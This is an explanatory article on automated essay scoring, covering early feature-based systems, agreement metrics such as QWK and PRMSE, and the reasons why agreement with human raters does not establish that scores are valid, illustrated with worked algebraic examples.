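# Neural network essay scoring: predictive accuracy and measurement validity

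## What is automated essay scoring, and how was it done before neural networks?

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to give a student's essay a score close to the one a trained human reader would give. Research on it began in the 1960s, and testing organisations have used it commercially since the late 1990s. For most of that time the programs were feature-based, meaning that people decided what to measure in an essay, such as error rate or word length, and a statistical procedure usually determined how much each measurement counted. Since 2016 research has moved to neural networks, which learn their own numerical representation of an essay from data.

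Neural networks often predict human ratings better than the older programs did, but they make it harder to establish validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation and use of scores. The tension between predicting a rating and measuring writing ability long predates neural networks. It is easiest to see in the older programs, because anyone with access to their features and weights can see what went into a score.

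### The scoring task

An essay test gives students a writing task, which the research literature calls a "prompt" (a word that now also means the text people type into a chatbot). A rubric describes what an essay must show to earn each score. Trained raters use the rubric to give each essay a holistic score for its overall quality, several trait scores for qualities such as organization or grammar, or both.

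Li and Ng (2024), in *Automated Essay Scoring*, reprint a typical scored essay. Students had to write a persuasive letter to their local newspaper about how computers affect people. One student argues that computers are good for people because they help with research, provide entertainment ("it gives people entertainment, such as myspace"), and let people talk to others in distant countries. The essay earns a 3 on a rubric from 1 to 6. It takes a position, but it names a few websites without explaining how computers improve access to entertainment. It has an introduction, three reasons and a conclusion, but the ideas within each reason are poorly connected, and the phrase "so as you can see" appears three times. The student addresses the newspaper without making clear what the editor should do.

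Those reasons follow the rubric closely. An essay earns a 3 for some organization and minimally elaborated reasons, and a 4 for adequately elaborated reasons with a mix of general and specific detail. The essay is also full of misspellings ("benifet", "resson"), but none of the rubric's six descriptions mentions spelling. A program that counts spelling errors might still predict the score fairly well, since students who elaborate little on their reasons may also tend to spell badly.

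Rubrics exist because readers without them look for different things. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) describes a 1961 study in which Paul Diederich and colleagues asked 53 readers, including academics, lawyers, editors and business executives, to sort student essays by merit without defining merit. The researchers analysed which readers agreed with each other and found five groups. One group cared most about ideas, and the others about form, flavour, mechanics or wording. Findings like these led to general scoring criteria and then to rubrics. The rating that a program learns to predict therefore depends partly on the rubric and on how the raters were trained to use it.

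The usual procedure for building a scorer has changed little. Human readers score a sample of up to several hundred essays, and the program finds the combination of measurements that best predicts those scores. The developers then test it on a second sample of human-scored essays that were not used in the fitting, because a model with enough adjustable weights can match almost any set of scores it was fitted to.

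### Project Essay Grade

Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut started the first automated essay scoring program, Project Essay Grade, in December 1964. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani report that a system with 32 features reached an adjusted multiple R of 0.65 with the average human score on 276 essays by high-school students. Multiple R is the correlation between the human scores and the best weighted sum of the features. Its square, here about 42%, is the share of variation in the human scores that the features account for.

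Page did not believe the computer judged writing as a teacher does, and he coined two words to mark the difference. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that matters to a human judge, such as apt choice of words. A "prox" is something a computer can count that approximates the trin or correlates with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words, which the program finds by looking each word up in a list. Page was content "to settle for the correlates of these true characteristics" because nobody understood how a judge thinks well enough to program it.

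A year after that first result Page, in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, laid out the method step by step. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays from grades 8 to 12. The researchers guessed which countable things might go with those judgments and wrote routines to count 30 of them. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, the computer produced the counts, and multiple regression found the weights that brought the following sum as close as possible to the teachers' ratings:

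predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₀x₃₀

Each x is one prox and each b is its weight. This version reached a multiple R of 0.71.

For a stricter test, Page's group fitted the weights on 138 essays and applied them to 138 essays by other students. Page printed the correlations among four teachers and the computer under the title "Which One is the Computer?" The values ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page considered the five judges indistinguishable for practical purposes. The computer did agree with the teachers about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was only moderate, so a program could match it while leaving most of the variation in any one teacher's grades unexplained.

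Critics at the time granted that a computer might grade mechanics but doubted that it could grade creativity. To test this, Page had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight teachers rating each essay. He then used the same 30 proxes to predict each trait. After a correction for the number of predictors, the correlation was 0.66 for creativity and 0.64 for mechanics, with organization lowest at 0.55. Page took this as a success for the computer, but it can equally be read as a warning, because none of the 30 proxes comes close to measuring creativity. They are features such as commas, dashes, prepositions and word lengths, and by Page's own account the programs "largely ignored order and sequence". The creativity ratings evidently correlated with features of the essays that such counts capture.

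Page returned to the project in the 1990s with grammar checkers and programs that label parts of speech. Education Week (1995) reported on a trial that used essays from a test 33 states used to license teachers. The testing company supplied 1,314 essays that at least two judges had rated, and the researchers used 1,014 of them to tune the program. *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Ben-Simon and Bennett, 2007) lists the results for the trial's test sample of 300. The computer's scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with each of six human ratings, compared with 0.65 between pairs of human ratings. A program can agree with raters better than they agree with each other because each rater's scores include some inconsistency that other raters don't share, and a model that learns from many ratings averages out much of it.

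### e-rater

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the TOEFL test of English, has used its program e-rater since 1999. The first version computed about 60 features and used a statistical procedure to pick the 8 to 12 that best predicted the ratings for each writing task, so what counted as good writing could change between tasks. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a second version that uses the same small set of features for every task, chosen for their meaning as well as their predictive power.

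Four of the ten features are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. For each, the program counts the errors, adds one, divides by the number of words in the essay and takes the logarithm. Adding one avoids taking the logarithm of zero when an essay has no errors, but it also gives longer error-free essays a lower error rate. An error-free essay of 100 words gets a rate of 1/100, and one of 400 words gets 1/400.

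Two more features, organization and development, measure structure. A component trained on human-annotated essays labels each stretch of text as introduction, thesis, main point, support or conclusion. The organization feature compares these labels with a five-paragraph template that has an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion. A missing piece lowers the feature's value, but a fourth main point does not raise it. The development feature is the average length of the labelled pieces. Two further features measure vocabulary by how rare the words are in general English and how long they are on average.

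The last two compare the essay's words with those in essays that humans have already scored on the same writing task. For each score level s, every word i receives a weight

Wᵢₛ = (Fᵢₛ / MaxFₛ) × log(N / Nᵢ)

where Fᵢₛ is how often the word occurs in essays at that level, MaxFₛ is the count of the commonest word at that level, N is the number of training essays and Nᵢ is the number of them that contain the word. The first factor is large for words that essays at this level use often. The second shrinks towards zero for words that nearly every essay uses. The new essay gets a similar list of weights, and the program computes the cosine between that list and the list for each level, a number that is 1 when the two are proportional and 0 when they share no words. One feature records which score level the essay most resembles, and the other records how much it resembles the top level.

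The final score is a weighted average of the features. The program standardizes each feature (subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation), multiplies it by its weight, adds up the results and rescales the total so that machine scores have the same mean and spread as a single human rater's. Regression can supply the weights, or experts can set them by hand. Attali and Burstein found that weights that were not statistically optimal worked about as well. In their fitted models, organization and development generally had the largest weights, while the two features for task vocabulary together made up only about 15% of the total weight on average. They also found that one model for all the tasks in a testing programme performed about as well as a separate model for each.

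### What an inspector could read off

A weighted sum is easy to inspect. Page's published table lists each prox's correlation with the teachers' ratings and its weight in the regression. Seven of the 30 proxes show how much such a table reveals and where it can mislead.

| Prox | Correlation with ratings | Weight in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Essay length in words | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Variation in word length | 0.53 | 0.30 |
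| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Words on a list of common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Average sentence length | 0.04 | −0.13 |
| Number of paragraphs | 0.06 | −0.11 |

Essay length and variation in word length have the largest weights. The weights are in standard units, so an essay one standard deviation longer than another, and identical on every other prox, gets a predicted rating 0.32 standard deviations higher. The use of common words correlates strongly with low ratings but has almost no weight, most likely because common words tend to be short and the word-length measures already contain the same information. Essays with more paragraphs tend to get slightly higher ratings, but the number of paragraphs has a negative weight when combined with the other proxes. Each weight describes what a feature adds given all the others, so the negative weight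 in the last row is not evidence that teachers dislike paragraphs.

Ben-Simon and Bennett carried out an inspection of this kind on e-rater, in a configuration with 12 features grouped into five dimensions. Their essays came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's survey of school achievement. Two committees, each of five writing experts, said how much each dimension ought to count, first in the abstract and then again after they had learned how e-rater measures it. Committee 1 also saw the program's own weights before its final decision; committee 2 did not. These are the percentages for one of the two writing tasks:

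| Dimension | e-rater | Committee 1, first | Committee 1, final | Committee 2, first | Committee 2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 43 | 13 | 25 | 16 | 23 |
| Organization and development | 14 | 37 | 24 | 36 | 29 |
| Topical analysis | 6 | 28 | 19 | 35 | 40 |
| Word complexity | 8 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| Essay length | 30 | 11 | 19 | 4 | 2 |

The committees' initial weights were close to each other but far from e-rater's. The experts wanted nearly two thirds or more of the score to come from organization and content, while e-rater drew 20% from them. Its 30% weight for essay length was a default that ETS commonly used at the time, not a value derived from the data. Developers often fixed this weight by hand to keep length from counting for too much. Length probably also partly explains why, in contrast, organization and development weighed most in Attali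 and Burstein's models. Their ten features leave out the total number of words, but the number of labelled pieces multiplied by their average length comes close to it.

The experts also objected to the features themselves. They pointed out that the five-paragraph essay was the only structure the program rewarded, that harder words are not necessarily better, and that length counted towards the score although the rubric did not mention it. They found no measure of personal voice, figurative language or awareness of audience. Such specific objections are possible only when the developer names and publishes the features, which not every developer did. IntelliMetric, a rival commercial program, used some 400 features, but its owner did not disclose exactly what they were, and the later versions of Project Essay Grade were not much more open.

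### Intelligent Essay Assessor and semantic similarity

The Intelligent Essay Assessor, which researchers at the University of Colorado created in 1997, focused on an essay's content because counts of commas and errors reveal little about its meaning. It relies mainly on latent semantic analysis, a method from information retrieval that turns words and passages into lists of numbers (vectors) so that texts about the same thing are close together even when they use different words.

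The method starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each passage in a body of text, such as textbooks on the essay topic. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the passage, adjusted to give less weight to words that reveal little about the passage. Singular value decomposition, a matrix technique, then compresses the table so that each word becomes a vector of a few hundred numbers. Landauer, in *Pasteur's Quadrant, Computational Linguistics, LSA, Education*, puts the best number at 300 to 500. An essay's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, and the cosine between two essay vectors measures how similar the essays are in content.

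Landauer, Foltz and Laham (1998), in *Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis*, describe five ways to turn similarity into a score. In the most direct method, instructors grade a sample of essays, and the program finds the few that are most similar to the new essay and averages their grades, weighted by similarity. If the three nearest essays have grades of 4, 4 and 3 and cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the new essay receives (0.9×4 + 0.8×4 + 0.6×3) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6), or about 3.7. Another method requires no graded essays and uses the cosine similarity between the student's answer and an expert's model answer. Scores from all five methods correlated with expert graders' scores about as well as the graders' scores correlated with each other.

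Because a sum is the same in any order, the method treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as identical. Landauer argues that word choice carries most of the information in a sentence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and sentences of 20, the choice of words can carry up to 332 bits and their order at most 61, so word choice accounts for up to 84% of the total. The calculation assumes that every combination and ordering is equally likely, which is not true of any real language, and that a bit of word choice matters as much to a reader as a bit of word order. An essay's argument often depends on a "not" or a "because". Landauer concedes that the method cannot handle negation or mathematical answers and does poorly on short answers. The developers added other measures, including statistical estimates of how well the words follow the normal order of English. The commercial program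 reported scores for content, style and mechanics and combined them by regression.

This program is harder to inspect than e-rater. A person can trace the content score to the graded essays nearest to the new one, read them, and judge whether the comparison is fair. But the several hundred numbers in an essay's vector don't correspond to named features. Later neural models share this property with latent semantic analysis, since they also learn unnamed numbers from data.

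### The ASAP competition and its data

Results like these mostly came from separate tests with their own essays and raters, which made programs hard to compare. That changed in 2012, when the Hewlett Foundation sponsored the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a public competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts data analysis contests. Participants had to predict the human scores of school students' essays. The organisers released the data, which became the field's standard benchmark. The essay about computers that scored a 3 comes from this dataset.

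ASAP holds about 13,000 rated essays on eight writing tasks, with up to 1,800 essays per task. Two tasks are persuasive, two are narrative, and four require students to respond to a text they have read. Scores run from 0 to 3 on two tasks, from 0 to 4 on two others, and from 0 to 30 and 0 to 60 on the two narrative tasks. The score for the letter about computers is the sum of two raters' scores on the six-point rubric, so it runs from 2 to 12. A one-point error is therefore much more serious on a 0-to-3 task than on the 0-to-60 task.

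The data have flaws that affect all the research built on them. Critics of the competition observed that many responses are closer to paragraphs than to essays, and that raters scored half the tasks for content rather than writing ability. On some tasks, when the two raters disagreed, the higher rating became the official score, which favours programs that round up.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

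The competition's measure of success was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), and it has remained the field's usual yardstick. It compares two sets of scores, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce, and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. With O for the observed table of human scores against machine scores and E for the table that chance would produce,

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

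Here i is the human score, j is the machine score and K is the number of possible scores. The chance count Eᵢⱼ is the total of row i times the total of column j, divided by the number of essays. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose a human and a machine both score 20 essays on a scale from 1 to 3:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
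|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Human 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Human 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The human and the machine agree exactly on 16 of the 20 essays, or 80%, and differ by one point on the other four. On a three-point scale, a one-point difference has a weight of 1/4 and a two-point difference a weight of 1, so the observed disagreement is 4 × 1/4 = 1. Both the human and the machine gave five 1s, ten 2s and five 3s. If their scores were paired at random, we would expect 5 × 10 / 20 = 2.5 essays in each of the four cells that are one point off, and 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 in each of the two cells that are two points off. The expected disagreement is therefore 10 × 1/4 + 2.5 × 1 = 5, and QWK is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

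QWK and exact agreement are both 0.80 here by coincidence. If the machine instead matched the human on 18 of the 20 essays, but gave a score of 3 to an essay the human scored 1 and a score of 1 to an essay the human scored 3, exact agreement would rise to 0.90. QWK would fall to 0.60, because the observed disagreement would double to 2 while the expected disagreement stayed at 5.

A machine that gives every essay a 2 still agrees exactly with the human on ten of the 20, or 50%. The other ten each carry a weight of 1/4, so the observed disagreement is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. Because all the machine's scores are in one column, the chance table is identical to the observed one. The expected disagreement is therefore also 2.5, and QWK is 0.

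## Why does agreement with human raters not prove that a score is valid?

A high correlation or QWK shows that a program gives much the same scores as human raters, but not what those scores measure. Two raters can agree because both recognise good writing, or because both give extra credit for something outside the rubric, such as length. A program trained on their ratings will reproduce both kinds of agreement, and the correlation or QWK does not distinguish between them.

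### What makes a score valid

Williamson (2024), in *Validity of Automated Scoring*, an essay reprinted from 2003, cites the measurement specialist Edward Cureton's 1951 definition of validity. Cureton wrote that the essential question about a test is how well it does its job, and that the same test may do one job well and another badly. Lee Cronbach later added that people validate an interpretation of test data, not the test itself. An essay score might be good evidence that a student can write a clear page in half an hour but poor evidence that the student can write a research report.

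In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the ETS psychologist Samuel Messick argued that a judgment of validity must cover both how people interpret scores and how they act on them. He held that no "simple correlation coefficient" between a test and a criterion, the measure against which researchers check a score, could settle that judgment. For an essay-scoring program, the criterion is nearly always a human rating.

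Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment leaves out important parts of the construct, the ability it is meant to measure. A scoring program has this problem if it measures grammar and vocabulary but not whether the reasons support the thesis. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ because of something outside the construct. The irrelevant factor can make a test harder for some people. For instance, a weak reader might do badly on the ASAP tasks that include a text to read, for reasons unrelated to writing. It can also make a test easier, as when a student has memorised an all-purpose introduction. Messick thought both threats were present in every assessment.

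Whether a skill is irrelevant depends on how the test's construct is defined, and Messick called this "a tricky and contentious issue". He pointed out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Spelling raises the same issue in essay scoring. The rubric for the letter about computers does not mention spelling, so a program that lowers scores for misspellings adds irrelevant variance. That variance would be relevant if the rubric covered the conventions of written English.

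Messick also discussed construct representation, the psychologist Susan Embretson's term for how far people's responses to a task depend on the processes and knowledge that the construct involves. Applied to a scorer, the idea concerns how far the scoring process draws on the qualities that make up good writing. Page's distinction between trins and proxes was an early version of this idea. Two programs may give identical scores to a thousand essays even if only one of them draws on the qualities of good writing.

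### From the essay to a decision

Messick's view of validity is demanding and gives researchers little help in deciding what to study first. Michael Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) proposes that they first write out the "interpretive argument", meaning all the inferences and assumptions that lead from a test score to the conclusions and decisions based on it. It proposes that they then build a "validity argument", which assesses whether those inferences are plausible and concentrates on the most doubtful ones.

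Kane warned that without such a plan, researchers tend to choose evidence for convenience and in the worst case treat one "easy" kind as a complete answer. In essay scoring, agreement with raters is the easy kind, because every developer already has the ratings.

In later work Kane distinguished four types of inference. Suppose a school uses the letter about computers to decide whether the student who wrote it should take a remedial writing class. The scoring inference goes from the letter to its score, and it depends on the rubric being suitable and the score following it. Generalization goes from this one score to the average the student would earn over many similar tasks, occasions and raters. Extrapolation goes from test essays to the student's writing elsewhere, such as in history coursework. The decision inference depends on students with this score doing better in the remedial class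 than in the ordinary one.

Agreement between a program and its raters is direct evidence only for the scoring inference, and even then it does not show whether the raters followed the rubric. It also cannot show that a student who earned a 3 for a persuasive letter would earn a 3 for a story, or that the remedial class helps.

Research can instead start from the decision that a score is used to make. Williamson describes William Smith's work on the University of Pittsburgh's placement test, which was meant to put students in the right writing course. Smith and his collaborators studied how teachers decided on placements when reading the essays, and changed the procedure after each study. Placement became more accurate, and the system cost less.

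### The evidence that testing organisations expect

The main reference work in American testing is AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish jointly. The 2014 edition treats validity as a single judgment that can draw on several kinds of evidence. For an essay score they would look roughly like this:

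| Kind of evidence | What a researcher would check |
|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the writing tasks and rubric cover the construct |
| Response processes | Whether students write, and raters judge, in the way the interpretation assumes |
| Internal structure | Whether trait scores relate to one another as the definition of writing ability implies |
| Relations to other variables | Whether scores go with other measures of writing more closely than with measures of different skills |
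| Consequences | Whether the promised benefits occur, and whether any harm comes from a flaw in the scores |

A testing programme doesn't need all five for every purpose, but it needs support for each claim it makes. Strong support for one claim doesn't make up for missing support for another.

The response processes in the second row include those of the raters. AERA, APA and NCME ask researchers to check whether raters apply the intended criteria or respond to something irrelevant, such as handwriting when they are judging an essay's content. An agreement statistic cannot show which they are doing, because two raters who both dislike untidy handwriting will agree with each other.

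Agreement with raters fits poorly in the fourth row, as a relation to another variable, because the three associations describe a criterion as something operationally distinct from the test, such as later performance in a course. A human rating of the same essay is a second scoring of the same performance, with the same writing task, the same half hour and often the same rubric. Agreement with it is therefore closer to evidence of consistent scoring than to evidence that the test predicts anything outside itself. The associations also ask anyone who relies on a criterion to report how good it is, including how much extraneous influences affect it.

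A school system that adopts computer scoring to make grades more consistent gives up the educational benefit of training its teachers to grade more consistently. That loss can be a good reason not to use a program, but it does not make the program's scores less valid. A harmful consequence counts against validity only when it results from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance.

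The 2014 edition appeared before neural essay scorers did. Its publishers already knew of the tension, described in NCME's *Testing Standards*, between companies' proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate automated essay scoring. A revision is under way. The three associations appointed a committee in June 2024, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), and in 2026 AERA and NCME were still inviting their members to comment. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, found that respondents wanted the new edition to cover AI, machine learning and automation.

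### Human ratings as the yardstick

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a manual for tests in which people write or speak their answers, calls a program's accuracy in predicting human ratings a key piece of evidence. It also says that this is often the only evidence anyone provides, and that it "is not sufficient".

A program trained on human ratings will reproduce the raters' biases, so the case for its scores can often be no stronger than the case for the ratings. ETS therefore adopts Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang's list of eight things a developer should first establish about the ratings. Agreement between raters is one of them. Among other things, the developer also needs evidence that the rubric captures the whole construct, that raters' thinking follows the rubric, that raters score unusual essays accurately, and that a rating on one task predicts performance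 on others. All of this should hold across important groups of test takers.

Even with high-quality human ratings, a high correlation does not show that two scores measure the same thing. Reliable reading and mathematics scores often correlate highly, but that does not make a reading test an acceptable substitute for a mathematics test. A program could likewise match the human ratings closely by measuring something that tends to accompany good writing.

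### Is the test itself too narrow?

Even a perfect set of ratings can only describe what students wrote in the test. William Condon, in *Large-Scale Assessment, Locally-Developed Measures, and Automated Scoring of Essays* (2013), accepted that writing teachers' criticisms of automated scoring were reasonable but argued that they missed the more important problem, which is that the tests programs can score already underrepresent writing as writing specialists understand it. A short timed essay gives a student almost no chance to do research, respond to a reader's comments or rethink a draft, so it gives both human raters and programs little evidence of those abilities.

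This objection applies equally when humans score the same tests. It is therefore a reason to prefer other kinds of assessment, such as portfolios of coursework, but not a reason to prefer human raters for a half-hour essay. Machine scoring could still make the problem worse if its low cost encouraged schools to keep short essays and drop the alternatives.

Longer tasks also have a drawback. Messick described a conflict between studying one complex performance in depth and covering enough tasks to generalize from. A portfolio shows more about how a student revises, but a programme with limited time can collect less of such work from each student. AERA, APA and NCME also acknowledge that nearly all tests leave out something that some users would like to include. The force of Condon's objection therefore depends on what a programme claims. If it claims only that its scores show how well students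 draft a short argument under time pressure, a timed essay covers most of the construct. The objection is much stronger if the programme claims that its scores show readiness for university writing, because that claim needs separate evidence for Kane's extrapolation step, which agreement between scorers cannot provide.

### What a model learns from biased ratings

Some simple algebra shows how a model can agree better with raters and measure writing worse. Let H be the rating that one rater gives an essay, and suppose it has three parts:

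H = T + B + e

T is the essay's quality on the construct. B is a bias that all the raters share and that depends on something in the text. The last part, e, is random error, which differs from rater to rater and cannot be predicted from the text. In this example, T, B and e are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the ratings have a variance of 1.

Averaged over many raters, an essay's rating is its quality (T) plus the bias the raters share (B), each measured from its average. If one essay has T = 0.5 and B = −0.4, and another has T = 0.2 and B = 0.3, the first is better, but its average rating will be 0.1 and the second's will be 0.5. Adding more raters makes this wrong ranking more certain.

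Now train a model on these ratings. It computes a score M from the text, and training adjusts it to make the average squared difference between M and H as small as possible. Since e is unrelated to anything in the text, that average splits into two pieces:

average of (H − M)² = average of (T + B − M)² + 0.2

The 0.2 is the variance of e, which no model can reduce. The other piece reaches its minimum of zero when M = T + B, so training favors a model that learns the bias along with the quality. A model that recovered T alone would have an error of 0.4, twice as large.

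The correlation between two scores is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. When the parts are uncorrelated, the covariance is just the variance of whatever parts the two scores have in common. For the model that recovers T + B,

- correlation with a rating = 0.8 / √(0.8 × 1) = 0.89
- correlation with T = 0.6 / √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.87

and for the model that recovers only T,

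- correlation with a rating = 0.6 / √(0.6 × 1) = 0.77
- correlation with T = 1.0

Two human raters' scores share T and B but not their errors, so they correlate at 0.8 / √(1 × 1) = 0.80. Models are usually judged against this human agreement, which the biased model exceeds and the perfectly valid model does not reach. Using QWK would not help, because it equals the correlation whenever the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread, as they do after rescaling like e-rater's.

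The example so far covers only irrelevant variance. To add underrepresentation, split T into quality of language, with a variance of 0.4, and quality of argument, with a variance of 0.2, and assume that these two are uncorrelated as well. Consider a model that recovers language and B but nothing about the argument. Its variance is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so

- correlation with a rating = 0.6 / √(0.6 × 1) = 0.77
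- correlation with T = 0.4 / √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.67

This model's scores don't reflect argument at all, and a third of their variance is bias, yet they agree with raters exactly as well as the scores of the model that measures T perfectly. A model that gives the bias three times its proper weight, M = T + 3B, is even less valid. Its scores also correlate 0.77 with ratings, but only 0.50 with T.

Better agreement among raters does not necessarily improve validity either. Suppose training halves the random error by getting raters to attend to the same features, but those features lie outside the construct. The variance of e falls to 0.1 and that of B rises to 0.3. Raters now correlate 0.90 with each other instead of 0.80, and a model that recovers T + B correlates 0.95 with them instead of 0.89, but its correlation with T drops from 0.87 to 0.82. Williamson's remark that automated scoring can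 replicate the scores from "a particular reading of student writing" applies here, since a program can copy a reading accurately whether or not the reading is good.

### Correcting for random error with PRMSE

Measurement specialists can remove the effect of rater error, e, with a statistic called the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). It corrects a defect in ordinary agreement measures, which make a program look worse when the raters are inconsistent. Raters' consistency varies a lot. In the ASAP data, the correlation between raters ranges from 0.63 on one writing task to 0.85 on another.

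In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) used simulated data to measure how rater consistency affects human–machine agreement. They generated 10,000 responses with known true scores, then simulated raters by adding random error to those scores. Raters in the least consistent group correlated 0.40 with each other on average, and those in the most consistent group 0.80. The same set of machine scores correlated 0.69 with the average of two raters from the least consistent group and 0.86 with the average of two from the most consistent. Developers often try to allow for this by comparing human–machine agreement with human–human agreement, but in the simulation that comparison ranked some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones.

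PRMSE compares machine scores with each essay's "true score" instead of with its observed ratings. The true score, written τ here, is the average rating the essay would get from an unlimited supply of raters. The definition is

PRMSE = 1 − (average of (M − τ)²) / (variance of τ)

It is 1 when the machine scores match the true scores exactly, and 0 when they predict them no better than giving every essay the average score would. Nobody can observe τ, but two ratings of the same essay are enough to estimate the quantities in the formula:

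1. Take the difference between the two ratings of each essay, square it, average over all the essays and halve the result. This gives the variance of the random error.
2. Subtract that from the variance of the ratings to get the variance of τ.
3. Subtract it also from the machine's average squared error against single ratings to get its error against τ.

In the simulation, the uncorrected share of variance explained for one system ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the known value of 0.80. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 essays with two ratings each, although 500 may be enough when raters agree well. They also advise using PRMSE alongside other measures of agreement.

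But PRMSE cannot remove a bias that raters share. In the example, two ratings of one essay are T + B + e₁ and T + B + e₂. Subtracting one from the other cancels B along with T, so the first step finds only the variance of the random error, 0.2. The second step then gives τ a variance of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is the variance of T + B, so the "true" score includes the bias. ETS notes in a footnote that an error all raters make creates no difference between their scores.

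Subtracting 0.2 from each model's error against single ratings gives its error against τ. The biased model's error falls from 0.2 to 0, so its PRMSE is a perfect 1.0. The error of the model that recovers only T falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so its PRMSE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The valid model has the lower PRMSE because it lacks the bias.

| What the score recovers | Correlation with one rating | PRMSE | Correlation with T |
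|---|---|---|---|
| T and B | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| T only | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Language and B, no argument | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A second human rating | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Only the last column in the example measures validity, and no developer can calculate it from ratings. The simulation by Loukina and colleagues could not have revealed the problem because, as they state openly, every simulated rating was a true score plus random error with a mean of zero. Their results therefore support PRMSE as a correction for inconsistent raters, but are not evidence about shared bias.

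The phrase "true score" makes PRMSE easy to misread. PRMSE measures how well a program predicts "human rater true scores", as Casabianca et al. put it in their study of its use at ETS. But *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) treats a program's scores as a justifiable estimate of "the student's true performance level" if its PRMSE is high enough and comparable to that of a second human rater. In the table, the model that ignores argument has the same PRMSE as another human rating, so it meets the second condition, yet it correlates only 0.67 with T.

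PRMSE depends on which quantity the researcher chooses as the target. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) gives an example from ordinary test scoring in which the same answers predict a person's underlying trait with a PRMSE of 0.50 and the person's true total score with a PRMSE of 0.52. Each value equals the squared correlation between the target and its best prediction. The same relation holds here, since T correlates 0.87 with T + B and the square of that (before rounding) is 0.75. In essay scoring the target is the raters' consensus, which is not the same as writing ability even if it is called the truth.

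### What the example assumes

The variances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are invented to show what can happen and are not estimates for any real test. If the raters share no bias, T + B equals T, and a model that predicts their average rating perfectly also measures essay quality perfectly. A scorer can therefore agree closely with raters and be valid, so the algebra is not evidence that neural scorers are invalid.

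The example also treats bias and quality as unrelated, which is often unrealistic. Longer essays may get undeserved credit for length, but they also give the writer more room to develop an argument. If B and T have a correlation of 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the biased model's scores correlate 0.93 with T instead of 0.87. The scores are less distorted overall, but a student who writes briefly and well still gets too low a score.

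Another assumption is that the bias can be predicted from the text. Raters may share a dislike of untidy handwriting, but a program that works from typed copies cannot learn that bias. If all of B came from handwriting, the best possible model would recover only T. Its scores would correlate 0.77 with raters' scores, below the 0.80 correlation between raters, but would be more valid than any rater's. So when a program fails to match human agreement, the cause may be the raters' bias.

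The model in the example has also learned everything it could. Real models learn from a limited number of essays and may learn some parts of T + B more easily than others. If language is easier to learn than argument, a real model could be closer to the third row of the table than to the first.

Whether a score should include B also depends on what the testing programme claims the score means. Messick observed that when the only aim is to predict a criterion, a source of variance that affects the criterion is relevant, even if it would be irrelevant to a claim about the person's knowledge. A programme that claims only to forecast the scores a certain group of raters would give should therefore include B. Including B becomes a problem when someone reads the same score as a measure of writing ability. Validity falls further if writing ability means something broader than the quality of a timed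 essay. Suppose that T correlates 0.7 with this broader ability and that B is unrelated to it. The biased model's scores then correlate only 0.7 × 0.87, or 0.61, with the broader ability, despite their perfect PRMSE.

Ratings alone can't show how large B is, because a shared variance of 0.8 looks the same whether it is all quality or half quality and half bias. Separating the two takes evidence from outside the ratings. One possible source is the pattern of a scoring program's disagreements with raters. ETS notes that when a testing programme assigns raters at random, differences between two raters can be related to test takers' characteristics only by chance, but differences between a scoring program and a rater can be systematic. In the example, the model that recovers only T and the model that ignores argument disagree with raters by the same amount on average. But if a separate group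 of experts accurately judged only the quality of the arguments, the first model's disagreements with raters would be unrelated to those judgments, whereas the second's would correlate −0.71 with them, because it would consistently score the essays with the best arguments too low.

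## How does a neural network turn an essay into a score?

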